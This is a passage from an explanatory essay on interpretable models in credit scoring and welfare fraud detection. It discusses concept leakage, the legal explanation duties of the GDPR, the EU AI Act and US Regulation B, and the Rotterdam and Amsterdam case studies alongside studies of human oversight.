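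### Limiting how many concepts count

Srivastava and colleagues address this problem by limiting the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. For example, a model with 200 classes and 1,000 nonzero weights in its final layer has five effective concepts.

The table shows accuracy with a limit of five concepts. LF-CBM is an earlier concept model. VLG-CBM, the paper's own model, uses an object detector to check whether concepts are visible in the training images.

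| Images | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten everyday classes | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| 200 bird species | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Same birds, different network | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In the first three rows, the limit clearly separates real concepts from random ones. In the last row, random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 points, probably because that network's numbers already distinguished the bird species well. A limit of five therefore doesn't always prevent leakage.

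The limit has to apply during training. Keeping only the five largest weights for each class in three older models changed between 49% and 98% of their decisions. Showing a user the top five concepts of an unrestricted model is as risky as showing the top five of 300 features.

De Santis and colleagues later found leakage in VLG-CBM itself. To save work, its developers had looked for each concept only in images of the classes it was supposed to describe. If a program labels "red beak" only in pictures of cardinals, learning to detect a red beak is almost the same as learning to detect a cardinal. When images were labelled this way, a model using random words as concepts came close to the black box's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept across all images, accuracy fell substantially.

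They also changed how to count concepts. A limit of five per class leaves a model with three classes at most 15 concepts, even if the images vary widely. Their measure instead counts how many concepts it takes to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs. If five concepts contribute 50, 30, 16, 3 and 1, the first three cover 96%, so the count is three. (In a close case, the omitted 5% could still decide the outcome.)

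With an average of five concepts, the proposed model classified 73.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the black box. Its accuracy was 72.2% on ImageNet and 72.8% on skin lesions, compared with 76.2% and 79.4% for the black box. These are moderate losses for much shorter explanations. However, using random words as concepts still gave far better accuracy than chance, so some leakage remained.

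*Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a hierarchy to try to block leakage. With random concepts, accuracy on the ten everyday classes still reached 75%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Measures of leakage can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four concept models on how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. One model scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the class directly from the image instead of from its concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes similar "side channels" as a proposed remedy for leakage. They may keep leakage out of the concept scores, but the concepts then leave part of the decision unexplained.

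### Naming what a network has learned

Developers can also let a network find useful combinations of features and name them afterwards. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, do this for data in tables:

1. Train an ordinary neural network.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as a longer list in which few entries are active at once.
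3. Retrain the last layer to decide from this list, so the decision is a weighted sum of its entries.
4. For each entry, find the training cases that activate it strongly and search for a simple rule that describes them. The rule becomes the entry's name.

XNNTab averages a macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores of all classes) of 0.81 on seven datasets with at most 58 inputs, the same as an ordinary neural network. XGBoost averages 0.83, a decision tree 0.76 and logistic regression 0.58. The comparison didn't include an additive model such as the EBM, which would have been a harder test for an interpretable method.

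The names are less convincing than the accuracy. Each entry is named by a rule, which Elhadri and colleagues check by recall, the share of the entry's strongly activating cases that the rule covers. In their census examples, recall ranged from 24% to 82%. The rule "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week" covers only 236 of the 978 people who strongly activate its entry. The search finds no rule for some entries, but the model still uses them.

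XNNTab also doesn't reliably reduce the number of things to read. On the spam data, it replaces 57 numerical inputs with an average of 3.3 active entries per decision. But on the forest data, it replaces 54 inputs with 115 active entries, and on the car data, it replaces at most seven inputs with 27. No name has more than three conditions, but many names overlap. Three of the census entries describe unmarried people with limited education, with age limits of 31, 34 and 37. The same three researchers acknowledge in an earlier paper on XNNTab, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), that several rules are redundant and could be removed.

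### Choosing features that people understand

The bank might do better to keep a few original features and make sure people know what each one means. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. One is used to predict whether customers will leave a phone company, from 19 features, and the other to predict whether someone smokes, from 24 medical features.

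For each dataset, they took the eight or nine most informative features and kept the five that people understood best. They compared these with the five most informative features, regardless of how well people understood them. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class.

| Data | All features | Five most informative | Five chosen partly for understanding |
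|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers | 73.3% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| Smoking | 83.1% | 75.4% | 75.5% |

Considering understanding cost almost nothing, but on the smoking data, the restriction to five features cost more than seven points. (The models with all features used mostly default settings and the others were tuned, so the comparison isn't exact.)

A program then turned SHAP values for the five features into sentences. When 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, those using the more understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for phone customers and 0.08 higher for smoking, and neither difference was significant. Another 60 people saw the two versions side by side and chose the one they understood better. They had an estimated 64.5% chance of choosing the version with the more understandable features for phone customers and 71.6% for smoking, both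 significantly above 50%.

Direct comparison is more sensitive than separate ratings, because people differ a lot in how generously they rate. But the choices show only which explanation people thought they understood better. On the smoking data, the selection replaced two blood measurements with age and weight, which are more familiar, but knowing what weight is doesn't tell people how the model uses it.

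### Whether names save readers any effort

In Lage and colleagues' experiments, each new concept slowed readers by about six seconds and each extra line of rules by about one. At that rate, a concept has to replace at least six lines to save time. A concept that groups 500 Facebook pages does so, but XNNTab's 27 entries for at most seven car features do not. Its 115 entries for the forest data also far exceed the maximum of 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

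Readers can understand a familiar name such as "cooking" without checking what the group contains, but they won't notice a wrong name unless they check. The 20 strongest pages in Ramon and colleagues' "cooking" group include those of a zoo, a job site and a maker of audio equipment. Their "crime" films include *Chariots of Fire* and *Titanic*, and their "drama" films include *Muppet Treasure Island*.

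The words in a group can be more useful than its name. In a model that identifies news posts about atheism, one group contained the words "Queens", "Bronx", "Manhattan" and "Beauchaine". Ramon and colleagues traced them to the signature of one author, Bob Beauchaine, who wrote 7.3% of the posts about atheism. The model had partly learned to identify him instead of the topic, and this problem was much harder to see from rules about single words.

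### Who checks the names

Ramon and colleagues named the groups themselves. De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to name each concept from ten images that strongly activated it and ten that did not. They call each name "only a hypothesis", so they also used GPT-4.1 to label up to about 1,000 images for each concept and trained the final concept detectors on those labels.

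On new images, the detectors agreed well with GPT-4.1's labels for birds, with an average AUC of 0.90. For skin lesions, the average was 0.81 overall and 0.67 for the worst tenth of the concepts. But if GPT-4.1 consistently misapplies a medical term, a detector can still score well by reproducing the mistake. De Santis and colleagues accept that these scores show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable. A dermatologist would have to check whether the concepts are right.

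The bank could check its own names more easily by giving two employees the list of names and asking them to sort the 300 features into groups without seeing the original groups. Readers would probably misunderstand the features that the employees put in the wrong group. With 190,991 features, the employees could check a random sample from each group, but they shouldn't check only the strongest 20, because those probably fit the name best.

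Even a perfectly named group may contain features that the black box treats differently. A developer could check this by replacing one feature with another from the same group, such as one cooking page with another, and running the model again. If the predictions often change, a rule about the whole group is unreliable.

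## What the law requires of explanations and overseers

European and American rules on automated credit decisions require a bank to give applicants the same kind of explanation whether it uses three features or 300, and the explanation is supposed to be short.

### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make alone and that seriously affect people. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 permits such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

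The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the rating, but it cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

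A Vienna court asked an expert what CK should receive. The expert said CK should get the data about her that the company had used, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. She should also get a list of other people's scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the answer. If the bank's model had 300 features with ten intervals each, Ana would receive 300 values and 3,000 intervals, as well as the other people's scores.

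The Court of Justice held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation", which must be concise and intelligible. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

The bank therefore can't satisfy the GDPR by printing its 300-term weighted sum, even though each term has a clear meaning and many researchers would call the model interpretable. The judgment doesn't ban black-box models. It suggests that a company might explain a credit profile well enough by telling the person how much the result would have changed with different data. This kind of counterfactual explanation can be short no matter how many features the model uses.

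The judgment also requires the explanation to let people understand which of their personal data the company used. This is harder to apply to 300 features, because a list of 300 items is hardly concise. The bank could perhaps put a short explanation on the first page and the full list in an annex. Ana has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct, so the list would be useful to her anyway.

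The explanation must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". Rudin objected in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court's wording seems to rule out a surrogate that gives Ana a plausible reason the black box never used. But the Court didn't say how faithful an explanation must be, and Ana can't measure that herself.

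If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person requesting it may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access in such cases. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work, so they could compare an explanation with the formula behind it.

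These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case wrote *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a model. Its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it, though a bank that builds its own credit model is both.

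Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with concise, complete and correct instructions. The European Commission's summary of *Article 13* mentions the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and risks, and the measures for human oversight. None of this obviously requires a table of 300 weights. The instructions could include a warning that the model is less accurate for applicants with short credit histories, which a loan officer would probably find more useful than the weights.

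Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after a system has met the other requirements, such as those on data, documentation and accuracy.

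A loan officer can understand a model's limitations without being able to simulate it. She might know that it often misjudges self-employed people and look more closely at their files. Interpreting an individual score is harder. If the model gives an applicant 560 points, the officer has to know what lowered the score, and with 300 features she will need a summary. Under Article 14, overseers are expected to use the interpretation tools available to them. If the tool is a post-hoc method that gives the wrong reasons, the officer will misinterpret the score even if she follows the instructions.

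The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened a related duty to train staff. Banks previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop this knowledge. The regulation also lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without these data, a bank could hardly check for such bias across 300 features that might stand in for ethnicity.

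### Later dates, and a right that may already apply

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
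| Article 86, on explaining individual decisions | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that this right covers decisions in which a human takes part. The phrase "main elements" suggests that the bank may give only the most important reasons.

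The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, and it postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which do not contain that article. Under the amended Article 113, every provision without its own date has applied since 2 August 2026, so on paper Ana already has this right. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit models as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to credit models because none is legally high-risk until December 2027. Ana could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the published list of high-risk uses, and that legislators would have postponed it if they had wanted to.

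Many banks may remain exempt for years after 2027. For high-risk systems already in use when the new requirements begin, the amended Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this also exempts older systems from Article 86. For a bank that updates its 300 weights every year, the exemption would depend on whether those updates count as a significant change. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Ana's rights under the GDPR don't depend on any of these dates.

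### Principal reasons in American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), adds the details that matter most for large models. The CFPB is the federal agency responsible for the regulation. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

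The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the connection with repayment is unclear to them. If a single factor, such as a past bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

Some lenders have an employee review applicants whose scores fall between approval and refusal. If the employee refuses one of them, the reasons must come from both the score and the review, though the suggested maximum is still four in total. When the lender has used a credit score, another law requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. This list doesn't replace the reasons for refusal, so an applicant may receive both.

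The CFPB later published two circulars on complex models. In the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, this applies even when a model is so opaque that the lender can't identify the reasons. In the second, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not choose reasons from the checklist in its sample forms if none of them fitted.

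The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. According to the NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, they were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. The NCLC also explains how lawyers can still use them in court. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or the commentary, so a lender that refused people without giving specific reasons would still be breaking the rule, even if its neural network was too complicated to explain.

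### A refusal notice from 300 features

Suppose the bank operates in the United States and uses an additive model, which gives an applicant points for each of the 300 features. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 600, and Ana scores 560.

The commentary accepts two methods for choosing the reasons. The bank can compare Ana's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Either way, it names the factors on which she is furthest below that average. Suppose the applicants who only just passed all scored 600, and the average for all applicants is 620.

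| Feature | Points below those who just passed | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 8 | 9 |
| Debt share of income | 6 | 8 |
| Age of newest account | 5 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 4 | 4 |
| Income | 2 | 7 |
| 30 monthly balances, together | 24 | 30 |
| Other 265 features, together | −9 | −1 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

Each monthly balance costs Ana only 0.8 points by the first method and one point by the second. None of the other 265 features costs her more than one point. Using the first method, the bank could send this notice:

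*We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are your late payments, your debts in relation to your income, the age of your newest account and your recent credit applications.*

The second method would replace the age of the newest account with income. Both lists appear to comply with the commentary, so the bank can choose which one Ana sees.

Every reason in the notice is specific and accurately names something that lowered Ana's score. But the four reasons together account for only 23 points. If she had matched barely approved applicants on all four, she would have scored 583, and the bank would still have refused her. The biggest problem was her monthly balances, which the notice doesn't mention because the model divides them among 30 features.

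Whether the notice is legal depends on whether the monthly balances count as one factor or many, which the commentary doesn't say. If each balance is a separate factor, none is a principal reason, but if they form one factor, the bank has left out the most important reason. The bank would do better to group them and name monthly balances, late payments, debts and the age of the newest account. These account for 43 points, enough to raise Ana's score to 603.

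Grouping can also be too broad. Ana would learn almost nothing from "credit history", which could cover nearly everything in the table. The 2023 circular, which Compliance Alliance reprints, cites an example from Regulation B in which a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

So four reasons can be both specific and accurate if a few groups of related features explain most of the shortfall, but not if it is spread evenly over unrelated features. If Ana had lost 0.2 points on each of 200 unrelated features, any four would account for 0.8 of the 40 points. The bank could name four real factors, but calling them the principal reasons would be misleading.

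A neural network has no separate score for each factor, so the bank can't use either of the accepted methods. It may use another method if the results are substantially similar, but it has no results from an accepted method to compare them with. SHAP is the natural substitute because, for an additive model, it gives the same numbers as the second method with the signs reversed. But for a network, SHAP's top reasons can change from one run to the next, so the bank might struggle to prove that it named the right ones.

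The American notice would also give Ana little idea of what to change. In Europe, the bank could look for realistic values that bring her score to 600, confirm them by running the model, and share them with her.

### Whether a bank can meet these duties

The rules ask for different things depending on who reads the explanation.

| Reader | Source of the duty | What the reader should get | Must it be short? |
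|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant in the EU | GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes |
| Applicant in the EU | AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Not stated |
| Applicant in the US | Regulation B | Specific and accurate principal reasons | Usually four at most |
| Loan officer in the EU | AI Act, Article 14 | Enough understanding to monitor the system and interpret its output | No |
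| Regulator in the EU | GDPR and AI Act | Documentation and other information needed for its work | No |

A regulator can receive all 300 weights and test them with its own software. Under the European Union's amended AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can also get the documentation they need, in accessible language and machine-readable form, through the authority that supervises the system. The bank can prepare separate documents for regulators and applicants, so Ana's explanation doesn't have to be longer to give regulators the formality they need.

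None of these rules requires a short explanation that reproduces the whole model without error. Rao's objection that regulators are asking for something impossible, because a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, therefore doesn't apply to them. Ana is entitled to an accurate account of her own case, and an additive model can provide one even if nobody can take in all 300 curves.

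Rudin's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the explanations companies give. If a post-hoc method gives Ana a reason that the black box did not use, the explanation breaks the rules even if it is clear. Rudin would avoid this problem by using an interpretable model. Selbæk and Hammer are more optimistic about explaining black boxes with SHAP.

Frost and colleagues' hybrid of short rules and a black box would solve only part of the problem, because the Court of Justice has confirmed that everyone who asks is entitled to an explanation of a fully automated credit decision in the EU. The bank would therefore need a reliable way to explain the black box's refusals too, perhaps with counterfactuals that it has checked on the model itself.

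## What human reviewers can check in practice

A loan officer reviewing the refusal of Ana's application should check for wrong inputs and missing important facts, judge whether the model's reasons are sound, and overrule the model if they aren't.

| Task | Example | What the officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a wrong input | Ana paid late once, but the model received "twice" | The case file and the values the model received |
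| Notice a missing fact | Ana starts a better-paid job next month | The case file or a talk with Ana, and a list of the model's features |
| Judge the reasons | The model counts a new account heavily against her | A faithful explanation |
| Overrule | The officer approves the loan anyway | Authority and enough time |

Only the third task requires an explanation, but an explanation can also save time on the first. If 1% of values are wrong, a 300-feature file has three errors on average. Comparing every value with Ana's documents at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours, so the officer would want to start with the features that matter most.

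A list of top reasons can lead her to check the wrong features, though. Suppose the bank had recorded Ana's income as €3,000 instead of €4,000 on her first application. In the three-feature sum, her score would have been 1.5 instead of 3.5, and the bank would have refused her. But €3,000 is the average income, so SHAP would give income an attribution of zero, and income would be at the bottom of the list even though that error alone caused the refusal.

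### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the version from 2020 and 2021 and published its analysis with WIRED in 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe a gradient boosting model with 315 features and 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. Working out one person's score by hand could therefore mean answering 4,500 questions. The roughly 3,000 people in the top tenth of the ranking were at risk of investigation, and the city investigated about 1,000 of them a year.

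Caseworkers supplied much of the data without knowing what it was for. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED report republished by the Pulitzer Center, 54 of the features came from caseworkers' own judgments, such as whether someone's clothing suited a job interview. Their manual didn't mention that their notes fed into the fraud score, or that the software turned any general comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as "shows no desire to achieve results".

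A reviewer who read the file would have seen a favourable comment and would not have known that the model received only a 1. To notice this kind of error, she would have needed to see the values the model used. Even those could be hard to interpret. For example, about half the people in the data had a 0 for their native language, and the city couldn't say what the 0 meant.

In the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), the head of Rotterdam's income department says that staff always assessed the people the city's model flagged and decided whether to cut their benefits. But they did so only after an investigation had begun. Pepita Ceelie, whom the model flagged in 2021, had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her birthday. The city took more than five months to close her case and found no wrongdoing.

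The city's own auditor criticised the model in 2021. In Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, the auditor reported that nobody could trace how the city had settled the ethical questions, and that the people invited for a re-examination couldn't find out what part the model had played. Rotterdam paused the model that year. (Some later accounts credit the journalists, but their investigation came out two years afterwards.)

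### What outsiders found with the model in hand

Rotterdam gave the journalists the source code and eventually the trained model. It refused to hand over the training data, but accidentally left them in the code of a web page that displayed charts. Braun and colleagues could then test the model directly. To measure the effect of gender, for example, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and compared how many people scored above the cut-off.

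| Comparison, with all other features unchanged | How many times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 |
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 |

When a classifier has 315 overlapping features, a reviewer who changes just one of them can miss most of a difference between groups. Parents were over-represented among the high scorers by a factor of 1.7. When Braun and colleagues made everyone a parent of one child and changed nothing else, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from features that go along with having children, such as a past relationship. A reviewer who looked up the effect of "parent" in an explanation would have thought the model was nearly neutral between parents and non-parents.

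The model was also not very good at finding fraud. In the city's own evaluation, it did 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found that about 21% of recipients had broken some rule, so 1,000 flagged people would include roughly 315 rule-breakers, compared with 210 among 1,000 people chosen at random. The city would investigate the other 685 flagged people even though they had broken no rule. One outside expert called the model "essentially random guessing", which somewhat understates its performance if the 50% figure is right.

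Age had by far the largest influence on the scores, with young people scoring highest. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. If a reviewer had asked why a 25-year-old scored so high, "age" would have been a faithful explanation of the model's output, but she wouldn't have learned from it that the pattern was based on 52 people.

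The journalists couldn't find out whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others, because Rotterdam withheld the results of the investigations. Reviewers can't tell from the model file alone whether a group scores higher because its members break the rules more often, because the city investigated them more in the past, or because the model is wrong about them.

### Amsterdam's 15 features

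Amsterdam designed a much simpler system, called Smart Check, to decide which new welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes it as an EBM, the additive model that did well in the benchmarks. It had only 15 features, so its curves would fit on a few sheets of paper. The features included the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, but not age, gender or nationality.

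The human review was also better set up than in Rotterdam. The procedure in *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, had one employee check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigate it, and a third make the final decision. Staff also had training and written instructions against trusting the model too much.

The city first tried the model on past applications, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for several groups, including Dutch and non-Dutch citizens.

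| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in this sample and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved an investigation. When these rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't make all four measures equal, so someone has to choose which to equalize. Amsterdam chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

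To reduce the gap, the city retrained the model. Among past applications that had deserved an investigation, the city gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. The gap almost disappeared, but the correction widened another gap, between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't looked for.

In mid-2023 (sources disagree about the exact months), the city ran a pilot on real applications. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model scored nearly 1,600 of them. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than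 non-Dutch ones. The city official responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such bias very difficult to justify. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to the cut-off. More than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers normally flag about 7% of people. A cut-off that suited the training data was therefore too low for ordinary applicants. The cut-off doesn't explain why the bias reversed, but chance may have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of them and 16.4% of the men, the difference would be about 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

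Smart Check's transparency was useful. A council of welfare recipients and advocates read the list of features and got the city to drop some, including age. Journalists could inspect the model and confirm the city's bias tests. But the 15 curves showed neither the bias nor the poor performance. The city found both by checking what happened to applicants, and it could have run the same checks on a black-box model with 315 features.

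Transparency also didn't settle what should replace the model. The city went back to caseworkers, although it had found in its own tests that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation must be accurate to help a reviewer. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University compared explanation tools from seven companies with free ones such as LIME and SHAP, using credit models that had from more than forty to several hundred features. Some tools reliably identified features that contributed to credit refusals, even in the complex models, though no tool was best in every test. The study didn't test whether loan officers make better decisions when they see the right features.

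In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and to answer questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice. With it, people could do better than either they or the system did alone. Explanations did not add to this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

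A reviewer who accepts a model's recommendations more often can make more accurate decisions overall while catching fewer of the model's errors. Suppose a bank's model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes the loan officer five percentage points more likely to follow the model in every case, including the 20 where it is wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
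| Correct advice she follows | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice she corrects | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 82 | 85 |

The reviewer's accuracy rises by three points, although she catches fewer of the model's mistakes. In a trial that reports only overall accuracy, this would look like evidence that explanations help.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by deliberately making a model worse before giving it to people. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*), 457 clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions were systematically biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The AI's explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its predictions. Without AI, the clinicians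 were right 73.0% of the time.

| AI predictions | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about two of the eleven points the clinicians had lost, and that gain could be due to chance. Highlighting may have been the wrong kind of explanation for this error. It shows where on the image the model found its evidence, so a clinician would have to infer from odd highlighting that the model was relying on the patient's age. A written rule, such as "over 80, therefore pneumonia", would probably have been much easier to reject.

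The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If the bank's model is more accurate than its loan officers, letting them overrule it freely could therefore lead to more wrong decisions.

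In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications with different kinds of AI assistance. Lists of important features didn't make them more accurate than the other kinds did. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, mainly by making people follow the model more when it was right, even though people found them harder to understand. People also relied on the model more when its reported confidence was high, which helps only if that confidence is justified.

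In the apartment-price experiments, too, people who saw the model's weights were often worse at correcting a large mistake. These studies all used brief tasks, and most tested members of the public, so a trained auditor with more time might do better. But none of them gives the bank reason to expect that loan officers will catch more errors if they are shown an explanation.

### Caseworkers who saw only a score

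Professionals at work can be good at noticing facts that a model's score leaves out, even without an explanation of the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is a study of transcripts from 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where caseworkers decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. In some meetings, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be placed outside the home within two years. A model with 460 features produced the score from past records, using nothing from the new report.

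The caseworkers discussed each report first and looked at the score afterwards. If the score matched their judgment, they moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range useless. When a score differed from their judgment, they usually looked for a flaw in the model, for example that it gave too much weight to a family's history or lacked information about a recent injury. Across 207 reports, the researchers found only two in which a high score changed the decision.

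Some objections were sound, since a model that doesn't use the current report can't account for a new injury. Others were guesses. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model didn't use criminal records. A list of its inputs would have corrected this without an explanation of 460 weights. The caseworkers' training had covered where the data came from, though some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

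Ignoring the score isn't necessarily bad oversight, since Eiermann and colleagues didn't measure whether the caseworkers or the model were right about the children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county that tracked what happened to children. Teams of social workers could consult the score for some families but not others. Access to the tool reduced children's later hospital visits for injuries by six percentage points, or 29%, although the share of families investigated stayed the same.

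Workers who had the score paid more attention to information it left out, such as the new allegation and which adult had custody. They did not simply follow the score, and they correctly identified some high-scoring children as being at low risk. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together the family's history. The researchers estimate that workers with the tool did at least as well as the tool would have done alone, though this comparison is imprecise.

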